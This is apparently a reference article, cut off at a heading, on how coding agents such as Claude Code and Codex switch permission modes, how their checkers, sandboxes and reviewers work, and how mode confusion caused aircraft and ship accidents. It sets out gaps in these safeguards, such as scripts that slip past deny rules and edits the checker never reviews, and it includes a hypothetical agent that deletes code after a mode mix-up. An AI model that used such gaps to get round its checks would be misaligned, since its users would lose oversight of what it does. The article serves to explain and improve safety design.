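# Switching AI agents between approval and autonomous modes: how it works and how it fails

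## What a permission mode is and why switching it can cause errors

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. A *permission mode* is a setting that determines which of those actions the agent may take without asking its user. Modes range from requiring approval before almost every change to letting the agent work alone, sometimes for hours. Coding agents, which write and repair software, have the most developed permission modes, and many let the user switch modes during a session.

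Switching modes can itself cause errors. The new mode does not always reach the software, the screen, the model and the user at the same time, and an action that was right before the switch may be wrong after it.

### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To carry out a task, it needs a second program, called the *harness*. The harness sends the model a request, carries out the actions specified in the reply, and sends back the result, repeating these steps until the task is finished. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. Anthropic makes this distinction in the product's glossary.

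The model requests a file change or a command by including a *tool call* in its reply. Each call requests one action. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, an inventory of the choices that harness builders face, treats the model as untrusted and calls its reply "a request, not a decision". The harness decides whether to run the call, refuse it, or ask the user. In every case, the model receives the outcome as text and uses it to choose its next step.

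Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence of steps for the request "fix the failing tests": the model runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds, reads and edits the relevant source files, and runs the tests again. Each step depends on the result of the last one, so nobody can list and approve them all beforehand. The harness therefore needs a standing policy for handling tool calls as they arrive, and the permission mode is the broadest part of that policy.

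In *Manual mode* the agent asks before most actions that change something, so it would probably ask this user before the first test run, before each edit, and before the second run. *Plan mode* lets the agent explore and propose a plan, but the agent should not change the user's work until the user approves the plan. In *Auto mode* the agent stops asking routine questions, and a *permission checker*, usually a second model, reviews actions in the user's place. *Bypass mode* turns off nearly all prompts and checks. Names and details vary by product.

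A permission mode determines only whether an action needs someone's approval. The *sandbox*, a set of limits enforced by the operating system, determines which files and network resources a command can access once it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* makes the same distinction. A command that tries to delete a folder outside the sandbox fails even if the mode allows it without approval. If the folder is inside the sandbox, the mode may be the only safeguard against deletion.

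A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Anthropic warns that the summary may not keep detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and "leave the database alone until I say so" could well be one of them. The agent can also start a *subagent*, a second agent that does part of the job in a separate conversation and returns a summary. The subagent starts without anything the user said in the main conversation unless the harness copies it across.

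### From fixed levels to a setting that moves

Designers usually trace the idea of *levels of automation* to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its well-known ten-step scale runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer choosing and carrying out actions, possibly without reporting back. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is roughly what a coding agent does in Manual mode. The idea spread slowly. Two decades later, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) still described the traditional approach as binary, with each task going either to a person or to a machine.

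A designer can use such a scale to decide once who does what, and operators then train on that fixed arrangement. But with a permission mode, the level of autonomy can change between one tool call and the next.

People have good reasons to want to switch modes. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports from a survey that developers do not want one uniform level of control, and notes that it is hard for them to specify the right level in advance. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, likewise advise designers to let users raise and lower their own involvement during the work. But when the level can change, users must keep track of which mode is active as well as learn how the system behaves. For that reason, Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend that a display show the current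 mode, what the system does in it, and what would make the system leave it.

A *switch* is any change of permission mode, whoever or whatever causes it. *Loosening* gives the agent more authority and *tightening* gives it less. A user can switch modes by pressing a key, but approving a plan can also be a switch, since the agent then starts to edit. Automation researchers use the term *indirect mode changes* for switches the user never directly commanded, such as when an administrator's policy takes effect in a running session.

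### Slips and mode errors

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly a thousand small blunders from everyday life and accident reports. He defined a *slip* as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. In many slips, the person has the right intention but does the wrong thing, as when somebody means to put the lid on the sugar bowl and puts it on the coffee cup. In a *mode error*, the intention itself is wrong because the person has misjudged the situation. They correctly carry out an action that would suit the situation they think they are in.

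Caps Lock is a familiar cause of mode errors, and the University of Alberta's course slides, *Human Error*, list it as an example. Someone presses the right keys for a password, but the computer rejects it because Caps Lock is on. Norman took the term "mode error" from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a writer who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the damage.

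*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a breakdown of person and machine together, so it would be unfair to blame only the user's carelessness. The user has to lose track of the mode, and the device has to interpret the same input differently depending on its mode. Even an inattentive typist would never have the password problem on a keyboard without Caps Lock.

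Expertise does not always prevent mode errors. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident from Degani's own driving. In slow, rainy traffic he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal and expected the car to keep slowing. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car shot into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

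The controls in that car looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged with the driver overriding it. When the driver released the accelerator, the car would keep slowing in the first state but would slow to 40 and hold that speed in the second. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system completely and accurately could not have told from the controls which would happen. The driver had to rely on memory, and they argue that a design should not require that. Investigators have seen the same pattern in aircraft and ship accidents.

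Unlike Caps Lock or cruise control, a coding agent contains a model whose behaviour, like the user's, depends on which mode it takes to be active. So either the user or the agent can make a mode error, an action that suits one mode while another is active. A user can type a remark that would be harmless in Plan mode when a different mode is active, and an agent can start editing when it should still be planning.

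### Four places where the mode exists

An agent's "mode" can refer to four things. The *enforced mode* determines which actions the software allows or blocks. The *displayed mode* is the one shown on the screen. The user and the model each have a *believed mode*, which is the one they take to be in force. For the model, "belief" is used loosely to mean the mode that its replies and tool calls presuppose, given the text in its context.

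A *transition failure* is a period in which the four do not all match. This reference introduces the frame to sort cases. It is not an established theory, though two recent works come close to parts of it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which covers breakdowns that users of coding agents describe in public, examines which part of the agent actually enforces each boundary a user can see. This corresponds to the gap between displayed and enforced mode. Joshi describes a class of failures called "two readers", in which two components interpret the same thing differently, for example when a prompt mentions a tool missing from the model's list of tools.

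Switching modes can cause errors because each of the four places is updated in a different way. In a session that keeps one mode throughout, each place has to be right only once. During a switch, the harness changes the enforced mode when it processes the keypress or the policy, and the display changes when the screen redraws. The user finds out by looking at the display or when something unexpected happens.

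The model cannot see the screen. It depends on what the harness puts into its next request, typically a short added message of the kind Anthropic calls a system reminder. Adding a message also saves money. Model providers charge less for the opening part of a request if it is identical to last time, so a harness that rewrites its opening instructions makes the user pay full price for the whole conversation again. For facts that change during a session, such as the remaining usage quota, Joshi describes the usual compromise as leaving the opening alone and appending a note, which reaches the model one message late. If a harness handles modes this way, mode changes also reach the model after a delay, normally a short one.

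A transition failure is a condition that may pass without harm, while a mode error is an action someone takes, often during that condition. How bad the result is depends largely on whether the enforced mode is looser or tighter than the user believes. If it is looser, the software will not stop an edit that the user does not expect. If it is tighter, the software usually blocks an action or asks an unnecessary question, which is annoying and causes serious delay mainly when a long job waits overnight for an answer.

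Suppose a user has asked an agent in Plan mode how to tidy up an online shop's checkout code. While reading the proposal, the user accidentally presses the key that cycles through modes, switching the session from Plan to Auto. The status line shows the change, but the user is looking at the plan. The user types, "The old discount module should really go," as a comment on the plan. But the model has been notified that Auto mode is on, and it treats the comment as an order. It tries to delete the module. The permission checker compares the deletion with what the user wrote, finds a sentence that seems to request it, and allows it.

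The first column of the table below shows the state of the four places at that moment. The second shows the same four places if the harness fails to notify the model of the switch. The third shows them if the user never presses the key and the model wrongly treats the comment as approval of the plan.

| | Accidental switch | Switch without notice to the model | No switch, comment mistaken for approval |
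|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced mode | Auto | Auto | Plan |
| Displayed mode | Auto | Auto | Plan |
| Model's believed mode | Auto | Plan | Auto |
| User's believed mode | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Result | The agent deletes the module | The agent revises its plan | The harness blocks the deletion |

In the first case, three of the four places agree on the mode and only the user has it wrong. The user made a mode error in Norman's sense, because the comment would have been sensible in Plan mode. The agent did what the current mode allowed, although a more careful agent might have asked what "should really go" meant.

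The second case ends better even though both the user and the model are wrong about the mode, because they make the same mistake and the agent keeps doing what the user expects. The module is safe only by luck, since the software would have allowed the deletion if the model had attempted it. In the third case, only the model is wrong, and the enforced mode still prevents edits, provided that the harness blocks them in Plan mode rather than just instructing the model to avoid them.

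The number of mismatches is therefore a poor measure of the danger. The harmful case is also the hardest to find afterwards, because the harness's log would show an action that the mode permitted, and the only evidence of a mismatch is what the user had in mind.

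## The settings that current coding agents offer

Anthropic's Claude Code has a single setting with six permission modes, while OpenAI's Codex has two separate settings, one for what the agent's commands can reach and one for when the agent must ask first. Both companies revise the details often. This description is current to November 2026 for Claude Code and to September 2026 for the Codex menu.

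### Claude Code's six modes

The table follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and includes changes Anthropic had made by November. It applies when the user has added no rules.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept Edits | The same, plus file edits and seven filesystem commands (including copy, move and delete) inside the working directory | Claude Code asks the user |
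| Plan | Reads, plus shell commands that the permission checker approves if Auto mode is available | Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reads, edits inside the working directory, and whatever the permission checker approves | Claude Code blocks the action and gives the model a reason |
| Don't Ask | What Manual mode runs unasked, plus anything a rule approves in advance | Claude Code denies the action |
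| Bypass | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks about or denies a short list of exceptions |

The number of prompts a user sees is a poor guide to how much authority the agent has. Neither Don't Ask nor Bypass prompts the user, but Don't Ask refuses every action that would otherwise need approval. Anthropic intends Don't Ask for automated test runs and scripts, where nobody is available to answer prompts.

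Claude Code does not enforce Plan mode's blocks if the user started an interactive terminal session with Bypass mode available.

The names can also mislead. In Claude Code's settings files, the value `default` selects Manual mode, which used to be the mode in which sessions started but no longer is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, citing a test in which the checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in Auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or an administrator's policy changes that.

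Claude Code still starts in Manual mode when a program runs it without a person present. It then denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has supplied a rule or some other way to approve it.

### How Auto mode reaches a decision

In Auto mode, Claude Code takes each tool call through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles it:

1. It looks for a matching rule. Users and administrators can write rules that allow a particular tool or command, deny it, or require a question. A matching rule usually settles the matter.
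2. It approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the permission checker, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.
4. If the checker blocks the action, the model receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule that the action broke.

Each step has exceptions. Writes to *protected paths*, such as the `.git` folder or the shell's startup files, go to the checker even if an allow rule covers them. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user whether to permit such reads.

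The checker therefore reviews much less than its description as a stand-in for the user might suggest. It never reviews ordinary edits to a project's source code, so an agent could rewrite every source file in the working directory unchecked. Skipping those reviews saves time and model calls. The user can undo the edits with version control, but only back to the last commit.

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code omits tool results from the requests it sends to the checker, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach the checker directly. As a result, the checker may lack information that the agent has just obtained. For example, if a command deletes a folder whose name came from an earlier command's output, the checker cannot identify the folder and blocks the deletion.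 The agent can try again with the full path written out.

By default, the checker blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, deploying to production, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install the project's declared dependencies and push to most branches of the repository it is working in.

Users can change these defaults through their messages. If a user types "don't push", the checker blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, even if the agent judges that a condition for pushing has been met. Permission has to be more specific than a prohibition. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. That permission then covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Anthropic recommends a deny rule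 for any limit that must hold, since compaction can remove the message in which the user set it.

If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code does not run the action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, it pauses Auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Codex's sandbox, approval policy and reviewer

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, and most approval requests occur when the agent tries to act outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three *sandbox modes*. With `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. With `workspace-write`, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the *workspace*, which is the current folder plus temporary folders. The `danger-full-access` setting removes the limits on files and network access.

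The *approval policy* determines when Codex stops to ask for approval. Under `on-request`, the agent works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it does not ask and must work within whatever limits the sandbox sets. A `granular` policy passes some kinds of request to the user and automatically rejects the others.

When the policy allows questions, another setting selects the *reviewer* who answers them, either the user or a second agent called Auto-review. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes a menu that combines these settings into three choices, shown in the first three rows below. The other two rows are combinations that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends for browsing and for unattended jobs.

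| Choice | Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | The user |
| Approve for me | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Auto-review |
| Full access | `danger-full-access` | `never` | Nobody |
| Read-only browsing | `read-only` | `on-request` | The user |
| Read-only, unattended | `read-only` | `never` | Nobody |

Network access is off by default in `workspace-write`. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. For other folders, where an agent's edits are much harder to undo, it recommends `read-only`.

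Until August 2026, Codex had another policy, `untrusted`, which let known-safe commands run and required approval for the rest. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, reports that OpenAI removed it in version 0.149.0, and that a session still configured to use it now stops with an error. Crosley finds no direct replacement for its most useful combination, in which the agent could edit the workspace freely but had to ask before running any command that might change something. Users who want that now have to write rules for particular commands. Five days after the release, OpenAI's documentation still showed the retired value in its examples.

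### How Auto-review works

Before Auto-review, users had to choose between frequent interruptions and Full access, which gave up oversight (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Auto-review answers requests to leave the sandbox in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Choosing it does not change the sandbox, including its writable folders and network limits.

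A review begins when the main agent requests an action beyond its limits, such as editing a file outside the workspace or reaching a blocked website. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up information without changing anything, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

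The reviewer then weighs the risk against what the user has authorised. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need clear enough authorisation. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions outright. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

After a denial, Codex instructs the main agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can overrule a denial, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also examines the retry and may deny it again.

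Auto-review and Claude Code's checker do similar jobs but differ in what they review. Claude Code sends its checker most shell commands that could change something, including those that affect only the working directory. Auto-review never examines a command that the sandbox already permits, so a sandbox that permits too much leaves it with little to review. It does receive tool outputs, which give it more context than Claude Code's checker normally gets but also expose it to any hostile text they contain. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes, especially in unusual or adversarial situations.

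### What two controls make clear, and what they hide

Separate controls make clear that what an agent can access is distinct from when it must ask for approval. A user who is tired of prompts can let Auto-review handle them without giving the agent network access, and a user who needs one more writable folder can add it and keep the prompts. With a single list of modes, switching modes may change both access and approval requirements.

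The drawback is that the effect of the approval policy depends on the sandbox setting, and vice versa. An approval policy of `never` produces the most restricted agent that Codex offers when combined with a read-only sandbox, and the least restricted when combined with full access. Crosley points out a less obvious problem with replacing `untrusted` with `on-request`. Some users had paired `untrusted` with `danger-full-access` to have a powerful agent that asked every time. If they make the change, most of the questions disappear, because an agent with full access seldom needs to request more.

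Even without the granular policy, there are nine meaningful combinations: three sandbox modes, each with `never`, with `on-request` answered by the user, or with `on-request` answered by Auto-review. Most people see only the three-item menu, but anyone who edits the configuration files has to deal with these combinations. OpenAI is also testing named *permission profiles*, which combine file and network rules. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, if any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting instead of the selected profile.

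Claude Code partly shares this problem because it has an optional sandbox. It can automatically approve commands that run inside the sandbox, even in Manual mode. The status bar then shows "manual mode on" while commands run that would otherwise have needed the user's approval.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users list commands that may run without approval. According to a reply in the forum thread *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, Cursor ignores this list when the agent runs in its sandbox, although the interface shows the list as active. The displayed mode then differs from the enforced mode. The user had reason to think that git commands would need approval, but they ran without it.

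Coding agents also have no common vocabulary for their settings, so it is unsafe to guess what a setting does from its name. Someone who knows Claude Code, for example, might assume that xAI's plan, auto and always-approve settings match Plan, Auto and Bypass mode. Open WebUI, a chat interface that can drive other companies' agents, describes its own `auto` setting as one in which nothing on disk changes until the user agrees. But when it drives Claude Code, it translates `auto` into Accept Edits mode, which changes files without asking.

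### One command under each setting

The settings matter because an agent can run destructive commands such as `git reset --hard`. Git is the version-control system that most programmers use, and this command returns the project's tracked files to a saved version, usually the last one. Any later changes to those files that weren't saved in git are lost, normally for good. An agent that runs the command to undo its own failed attempt may also erase a morning of the user's work.

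The next table assumes that no rule covers the command and that Claude Code's optional sandbox is off.

| Setting | What happens to `git reset --hard` |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Claude Code, Accept Edits | Claude Code asks the user |
| Claude Code, Plan | The checker reviews it and by default blocks it; if Auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code asks the user |
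| Claude Code, Auto | The checker reviews it and by default blocks it |
| Claude Code, Don't Ask | Claude Code denies it |
| Claude Code, Bypass | It runs at once |
| Codex, Ask for approval | It cannot finish inside the sandbox, so the agent has to ask the user |
| Codex, Approve for me | It cannot finish inside the sandbox, so the agent has to ask Auto-review |
| Codex, Full access | It runs at once |
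| Codex, Read-only browsing | The agent has to ask the user |
| Codex, Read-only, unattended | It fails, and the agent cannot ask |

In Accept Edits mode, `git reset` triggers a prompt because it is not one of the seven commands the mode approves. The delete command `rm` is one of them, so the agent could delete the same half-finished file without asking. Whether the user gets a prompt depends on which command the agent picks, even when the loss would be the same.

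Before a hard reset in Auto mode, Claude Code runs `git status`, a harmless command that lists unsaved changes, and gives the checker the result. By default, the checker treats a hard reset as one that would discard work. If there are no unsaved changes, approval is presumably more likely, though Anthropic does not promise it. The user can also clear the block by asking for that reset and naming the changes to discard.

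A user's own allow rules can override these protections. If a user has allowed every git command, the reset would run in Manual mode without a prompt. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules when a session enters Auto mode, but the kinds Anthropic lists don't include a rule for all git commands, so the reset would apparently run without review in that mode too.

Codex instead stops the command with its sandbox, which makes the `.git` folder read-only in `workspace-write`. Git has to write to that folder to carry out a reset, so it fails before it touches the user's files. The agent must then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. In Approve for me, the reviewer decides. Its policy covers destructive actions, but it can approve a reset that the user clearly requested.

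This protects git's records better than it protects uncommitted work. The sandbox still lets an agent read the last committed copy of a file from `.git` and write it over the current one, which erases any uncommitted changes to that file.

An earlier change to Codex's code, *core: add potentially dangerous command check*, made it ask before running any `git reset` that the user had not already approved, whatever the sandbox or approval policy. McKinney's *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* later exempted git commands because the check was blocking harmless everyday work. The sandbox still stops the reset in `workspace-write`, but Full access has lost the protection the check provided.

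### Protections that hold in every mode

Some of Claude Code's protections still apply in Bypass mode because they are checked before the permission mode. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Code first runs any *hooks*, which are the user's own scripts for inspecting tool calls. It then checks deny rules, rules that require asking the user, the permission mode, and allow rules, in that order. A deny rule or a hook can therefore stop a call that Bypass mode would otherwise approve.

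Bypass mode approves tools before Claude Code checks the allow rules, so those rules don't limit the agent to the tools they list. A developer who allows only file reading and turns on Bypass mode could easily expect a read-only agent, but the agent can use other tools too. To keep a tool from running, the developer has to deny it.

Claude Code also singles out commands that would delete a *critical path*, such as the whole disk, the user's home folder or the working directory. No allow rule or hook can approve such a deletion once Claude Code recognises it. The response depends on the mode:

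- In Manual and Accept Edits mode, Claude Code asks the user.
- In Don't Ask mode, it denies the command.
- In Auto and Bypass mode, it asks in the terminal and denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Outside the terminal it denies the command by default.

In September, Auto mode still sent deletions such as removing the home folder to the checker. By November, Anthropic had changed the default so that the checker no longer decided whether to allow them. It had also added an environment variable that turns off the prompt in Bypass mode, which means a command to delete the home folder can run without the user being asked. The prompt therefore appears in every mode only under the standard configuration.

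Both kinds of protection have gaps. The critical-path check covers only the deletion commands `rm` and `rmdir`, and can miss some of those. Windows PowerShell commands have a separate check. A rule against editing a folder stops Claude Code's own editing tools and the shell commands it recognises, but a script the agent writes and runs can still change files there. Some installed extensions can approve calls that a deny rule would block. Anthropic points users to the sandbox for a firm limit.

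Bypass mode removes most of the remaining safeguards. The agent can write to protected paths, including Claude Code's own configuration. No checker reads the conversation, so an instruction such as "don't push" works only if the model follows it. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host system. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code normally will not start in Bypass mode if it is run with administrator rights.

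Full access in Codex likewise removes the sandbox, and with it the read-only protection of `.git` and Codex's settings folder. OpenAI does not recommend this setting. The configuration OpenAI has published for its own use of Codex turns on Auto-review and permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, which rules out Full access.

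## Mode errors in aircraft and ships

Aircraft and ships had selectable modes long before coding agents existed, and investigators have documented their accidents unusually well. They can often use flight recorders, steering logs and sworn testimony to establish to the second which mode was in force. It is harder to establish which mode a pilot believed was in force, because a recorder stores what the pilot pressed but not what the pilot was thinking. The pilots in the two air accidents below died, so investigators could not ask them.

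| Accident | What the crew apparently believed | Mode in force | Missed cue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148, 1992 | Descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees (one of several theories) | Descending at 3,300 feet per minute | The autopilot panel, whose figures looked much alike in both modes | 87 of 96 people died |
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | Pushing on the controls would bring the aircraft down to land | Go-around, with the autopilot on | The go-around indication and the captain's own warnings | 264 of 271 people died |
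| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Satellite positioning | Dead reckoning | Two small abbreviations on the receiver's screen | The ship ran aground; nobody was hurt |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The steering had failed | Another station had the steering, and it worked | Nobody checked which station had control | 10 sailors died and 48 were injured |

### Air Inter 148: one number, two meanings

Air Inter 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. Its pilots could set a descent rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode, or a descent angle in flight path angle mode. They used the same knob for both. The panel showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as −33 and a descent of 3.3 degrees as −3.3.

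At a normal approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The descent lasted about a minute. According to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should still have been at 4,300.

The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) left several explanations open and did not establish that mode confusion caused the accident, though people often describe it as a plain case of that. As the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* lists the explanations, the pilots may have forgotten to change the mode or bungled the change, they may have set the wrong value, or the panel may have malfunctioned, which the French commission thought very improbable. Only failing to change the mode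 would be a mode error. A pilot who knew that vertical speed mode was on, but dialled in the "3.3" he had just used in the briefing, would have made a slip in Norman's sense, and the recorded descent would look the same as after a mode error.

A month after the crash, without waiting for an answer, the commission approved a warning to airlines about confusing the two modes, as the FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022) records. The commission later recommended two changes that don't depend on knowing what these pilots believed: showing the target value on the main flight display, where pilots check the result of a command, and changing the panel so that pilots could not mistake one kind of value for the other.

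### China Airlines 140: knowing the mode's name

The first officer of China Airlines 140, an Airbus A300, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally activated the go-around lever, which is used to abandon a landing and climb. The engines gained power and the aircraft stopped descending. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) identifies the activation of the lever as the start of the accident sequence.

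The captain noticed and told the first officer more than once to disengage the mode, but it stayed on. The crew then switched on the autopilot, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the landing path. In response, the autopilot, still set to climb, moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. When the captain took over and gave up the landing, the nose rose so steeply that the aircraft stalled.

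The captain knew which mode was on, but the crew seem not to have realized that in this mode the autopilot would stay engaged when a pilot pushed against it. Many people would expect it to disengage.

The recorders showed what happened to the lever, the mode and the stabiliser's position, but not why the first officer left the mode on after being told several times to cancel it. The University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* says this question "probably cannot be answered". FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese commission faulted the flight-control design, the crew and their training.

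### Royal Majesty: a switch that nobody noticed for a day and a half

The cruise ship Royal Majesty was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. Its autopilot got the ship's position from a satellite receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one, the ship's heading and its speed. The estimate did not account for the wind, which pushed the ship steadily west-south-west.

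The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp. After that it showed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) in small letters, on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the officers' console. It also had a connection for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not used.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the autopilot's part in the accident to a misunderstanding between two manufacturers. Without satellites, Raytheon's receiver sent estimated positions and marked them as invalid with a status flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver in that state to send blank fields or stop sending, so it had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. This is a case of what Joshi calls "two readers". The autopilot treated the estimates as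 satellite positions, and the central display looked the same as before.

Several safeguards failed because they relied on the same data. The autopilot sounded an alarm if its own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. After the switch, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed while the ship drifted. The officers also plotted the position on a paper chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the right position where the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C position with the receiver's that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with a 17-mile error a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

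The officers had more chances to notice the error in the last few hours, but they were, in the NTSB's words, "sailing the map display". The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane and assumed it was the buoy. It was probably a different one, about 17 miles to the west. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the receiver showed the ship on track. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

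The evidence that the officers were wrong about the mode is stronger than in the air accidents. A log of courses and speeds shows when the mode switched, and the officers survived and testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. The reasons for their mistake are inferred. Earlier losses of signal had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm, so the NTSB thinks the officers had come to rely on that alarm and took its silence to mean that all was well. The NTSB adds that after three and a half years of reliable service, they may have thought a second source was unnecessary.

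### USS John S. McCain: the wrong emergency

The destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn, with one sailor at the helm station controlling both steering and speed. The captain saw him struggling and ordered a neighbouring station, the *lee helm*, to take over the speed. During the transfer, somebody moved the steering there too. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, and he reported a loss of steering.

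The steering worked the whole time, but the crew began an emergency procedure for a steering fault, which made matters worse. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official account, describes control passing back and forth between the bridge and an emergency station at the stern, where a test turned the rudder 33 degrees to port (left). The transfer had also unlinked the two throttles. When the lee helmsman was told to slow down, he slowed only the port engine, which turned the ship further to port. The ship crossed the path of a tanker and collided with it about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

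The accidental transfer was possible because the ship was in *backup manual* mode, in which any station could take the steering by itself. In the computer-assisted steering modes, two people had to act before steering could move from one station to another. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), the captain preferred backup manual because the crew felt more comfortable with it, and captains of similar ships had told him the same.

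A second mistaken belief may have deprived the crew of their best chance of recovery. A button on the bridge console would have returned the steering to the helmsman, but he thought it would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step because she wrongly believed the ship was still in backup manual. These details come from Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the Navy and NTSB reports.

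In its findings, which PassageMaker reprinted, the NTSB states as fact that a sailor transferred the steering unintentionally, but says only that the transfer was "likely" made from the lee helm alone. Both sailors involved said they had been transferring thrust. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures. It lists backup manual mode among the contributing factors, so it would be wrong to call mode confusion the cause of the collision.

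### What pilots notice in a simulator

Nadine Sarter and David Woods used simulators to look for crews losing track of a mode. Accident reports cannot show how often this happens, because nobody investigates flights that end normally.

*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994) studied 20 airline pilots as they flew a scenario on a part-task simulator, which reproduced only some of the systems of a Boeing 737-300. The tasks tested what the pilots knew about the automation and whether they could follow what it was doing. The pilots mostly handled routine work well but had trouble in unusual situations with little time, such as abandoning a take-off while the automatic throttle was engaged. Most of their difficulties came from poor mode awareness or from gaps in their understanding of how the automation worked.

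A later study, published in 2000, put 18 experienced A320 pilots through a full simulated flight. Pilots still made mode errors, but because the A320 does more by itself than the older Boeing, there were also more opportunities for the automation to do something unwanted and the pilot to step in late or not at all. This second kind of failure is more worrying for anyone supervising an agent that works alone, because the supervisor can fail simply by doing nothing.

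In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots looked at readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode indications. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

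The groups were small and the researchers designed the flights to be awkward, so the error rates don't apply to routine flights. But the studies do establish that trained, current pilots lose track of modes even when the display is correct and in front of them.

### Automation surprise and indirect mode changes

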